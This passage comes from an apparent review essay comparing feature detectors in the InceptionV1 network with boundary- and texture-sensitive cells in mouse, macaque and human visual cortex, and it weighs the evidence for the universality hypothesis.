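The mouse cells only partly resemble the network's units. In InceptionV1, a high-low frequency detector compares two textures and largely ignores the direction of the stripes in each. The mouse cells require a specific pattern on one side, and for most of them a difference in orientation across the boundary also matters. The two sides also contribute unequally in the mouse cells, whereas the corresponding weights in the network are nearly symmetric. When Ding and colleagues removed the fixed pattern from a cell's best image, the response fell to 74 per cent, compared with 33 per cent when they removed the texture. The mouse cells therefore seem to belong to a broader class of boundary-sensitive cells, some of which closely resemble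 high-low frequency detectors.

The finding also does not quite meet the standard that Olah and colleagues set. Physiologists already knew of cells in cats that respond to texture boundaries, and Entezari and Bair had predicted cells that respond to blur contrast. Ding and colleagues did not need that prediction, because their method does not assume which feature will appear. This guards against finding a feature because one hopes to find it, though the two research communities were in contact. *Zoom In* thanks Sophia Sanborn, who co-wrote the mouse study, for discussing its links with neuroscience.

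### A test of the wiring

The same study is a rare test of Hubel and Wiesel's second step, in which cells gain tolerance by combining the output of less tolerant cells. Ding and colleagues used the MICrONS dataset, for which researchers recorded more than 75,000 cells in one mouse's visual cortex and then mapped their connections with an electron microscope. They scored each cell on a diversity index, which is 0 for an ideal simple cell and 1 for an ideal complex cell. They then compared 706 connected pairs of cells in the upper layers of V1 with 18,162 pairs whose branches run close together but do not connect.

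The index rose from the sending to the receiving cell by an average of 0.16 in connected pairs and 0.14 in the other pairs. Cells with a low index also formed more connections for the same length of shared path. Ding and colleagues call this the first evidence for a hierarchy of tolerance among individual cells within one layer of one area.

The evidence points in the direction Hubel and Wiesel expected, but it is weak. Most of the rise also appears in unconnected pairs, so the wiring accounts for only 0.02 of it, and the difference was barely significant (P = 0.04). All 706 pairs start from just 19 cells. The indices come from a model trained on the predictions of another model, because this mouse had watched films instead of still images. In three other mice, indices obtained this way correlated at only 0.46 with those from direct recordings.

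### Texture in V2 and in object areas

Texture distinguishes V2 from V1 in macaques, though the hierarchical picture has no special place for it. Jeremy Freeman and colleagues (2013), in *A functional and perceptual signature of the second visual area in primates*, used photographs of natural textures to generate new images with the same correlations between the responses of oriented filters at different positions, orientations and scales. For comparison, they made noise with the same mixture of frequencies and orientations but without those correlations. V1 cells responded about equally to both kinds of image, while many V2 cells responded more strongly to the textures. Brain scans of people showed a similar difference between the two areas.

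This fits the claim that later stages combine the output of earlier ones, since a V2 cell needs several V1-like filters to detect such correlations. But the combination detects a texture rather than a corner or a curve. The network's fur detectors and high-frequency factor are also built from simpler filters without first forming an outline. Ding and colleagues found some cells in mouse V1 that respond to any patch of a particular texture, so texture detection may occur at an earlier stage in mice than in macaques, although the mouse and macaque experiments used different tests.

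In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Akshay Jagadeesh and Justin Gardner (2022) studied the other end of the pathway. They generated images that contained the same complex features as a photograph of an object but in a scrambled arrangement. People could easily pick out the real photograph. The researchers could not identify it from brain scans of areas that respond selectively to categories such as faces and objects. The same test also failed on networks trained on ImageNet and on a model of macaque IT. Poor data could not explain the failure with brain scans, because the same scans predicted how well people sorted images into categories.

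The result makes the networks' insensitivity to global shape seem less different from how the brain works. But the people in the experiment noticed the arrangement, so their brains must represent it somewhere. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the activity of the same areas differently for each image, the real photograph stood out more. This resembles the finding that a network's hidden layers contain shape information that its answers do not reflect. In both cases, the output depends heavily on how later stages use the available information. The scans also average over many cells, so they could miss individual cells that respond only to the correct arrangement.

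### Matching responses and matching circuits

Most of these matches concern what excites a cell or unit. Like the shared edge filters, they are weaker evidence about how either works, because detecting arcs or changes in texture is useful to both. Ding and colleagues point out that people also use spatial frequency to separate objects from backgrounds and tend to see the finer region as the object. Two systems could detect the same feature through different mechanisms. The universality hypothesis covers circuits as well as features, and studies of the cortex have so far provided little evidence for its claim about circuits.

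Ding and colleagues generated their stimuli with a convolutional network, which might have biased them towards patterns that such networks represent easily. The network had three layers and was trained on the mice's responses to photographs from ImageNet. Testing the images on the living cells helps guard against this bias. On average, the twenty images produced 75 per cent of the response to the single best image, close to the predicted 85, while control images that matched the best image more closely pixel by pixel produced much weaker responses. Models with a different design also gave similar images. But the search through bird outlines and gratings took place only in the model, so the percentages for boundaries are predictions that nobody has yet confirmed in a mouse.

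Visual cortex also differs between species. Walker and colleagues suggest that small animals, which have less room for computation, might extract complex features early because this is faster, though less general. Ding and colleagues caution that the organization of V1 differs in important ways between mice and primates. Finding bipartite cells in mice therefore doesn't guarantee that monkeys or people have them. The evidence on curves comes mainly from macaques, so it may not apply to mice.

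A recent macaque study shows why brain cells and network units that respond alike may not be wired alike. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026) used light to tell excitatory cells from inhibitory ones while recording from the visual cortex. Excitatory cells responded to both simple and complex forms and became selective for complex forms only gradually. Inhibitory cells responded almost exclusively to simple forms. In InceptionV1, one early curve detector excites later detectors of the same orientation and inhibits those of the opposite orientation. A cortical cell generally either excites or inhibits, so a brain would need separate inhibitory cells that respond to curves to copy this circuit directly. If inhibitory cells mostly signal simple forms, the macaque probably separates a curve from its opposite in some other way.
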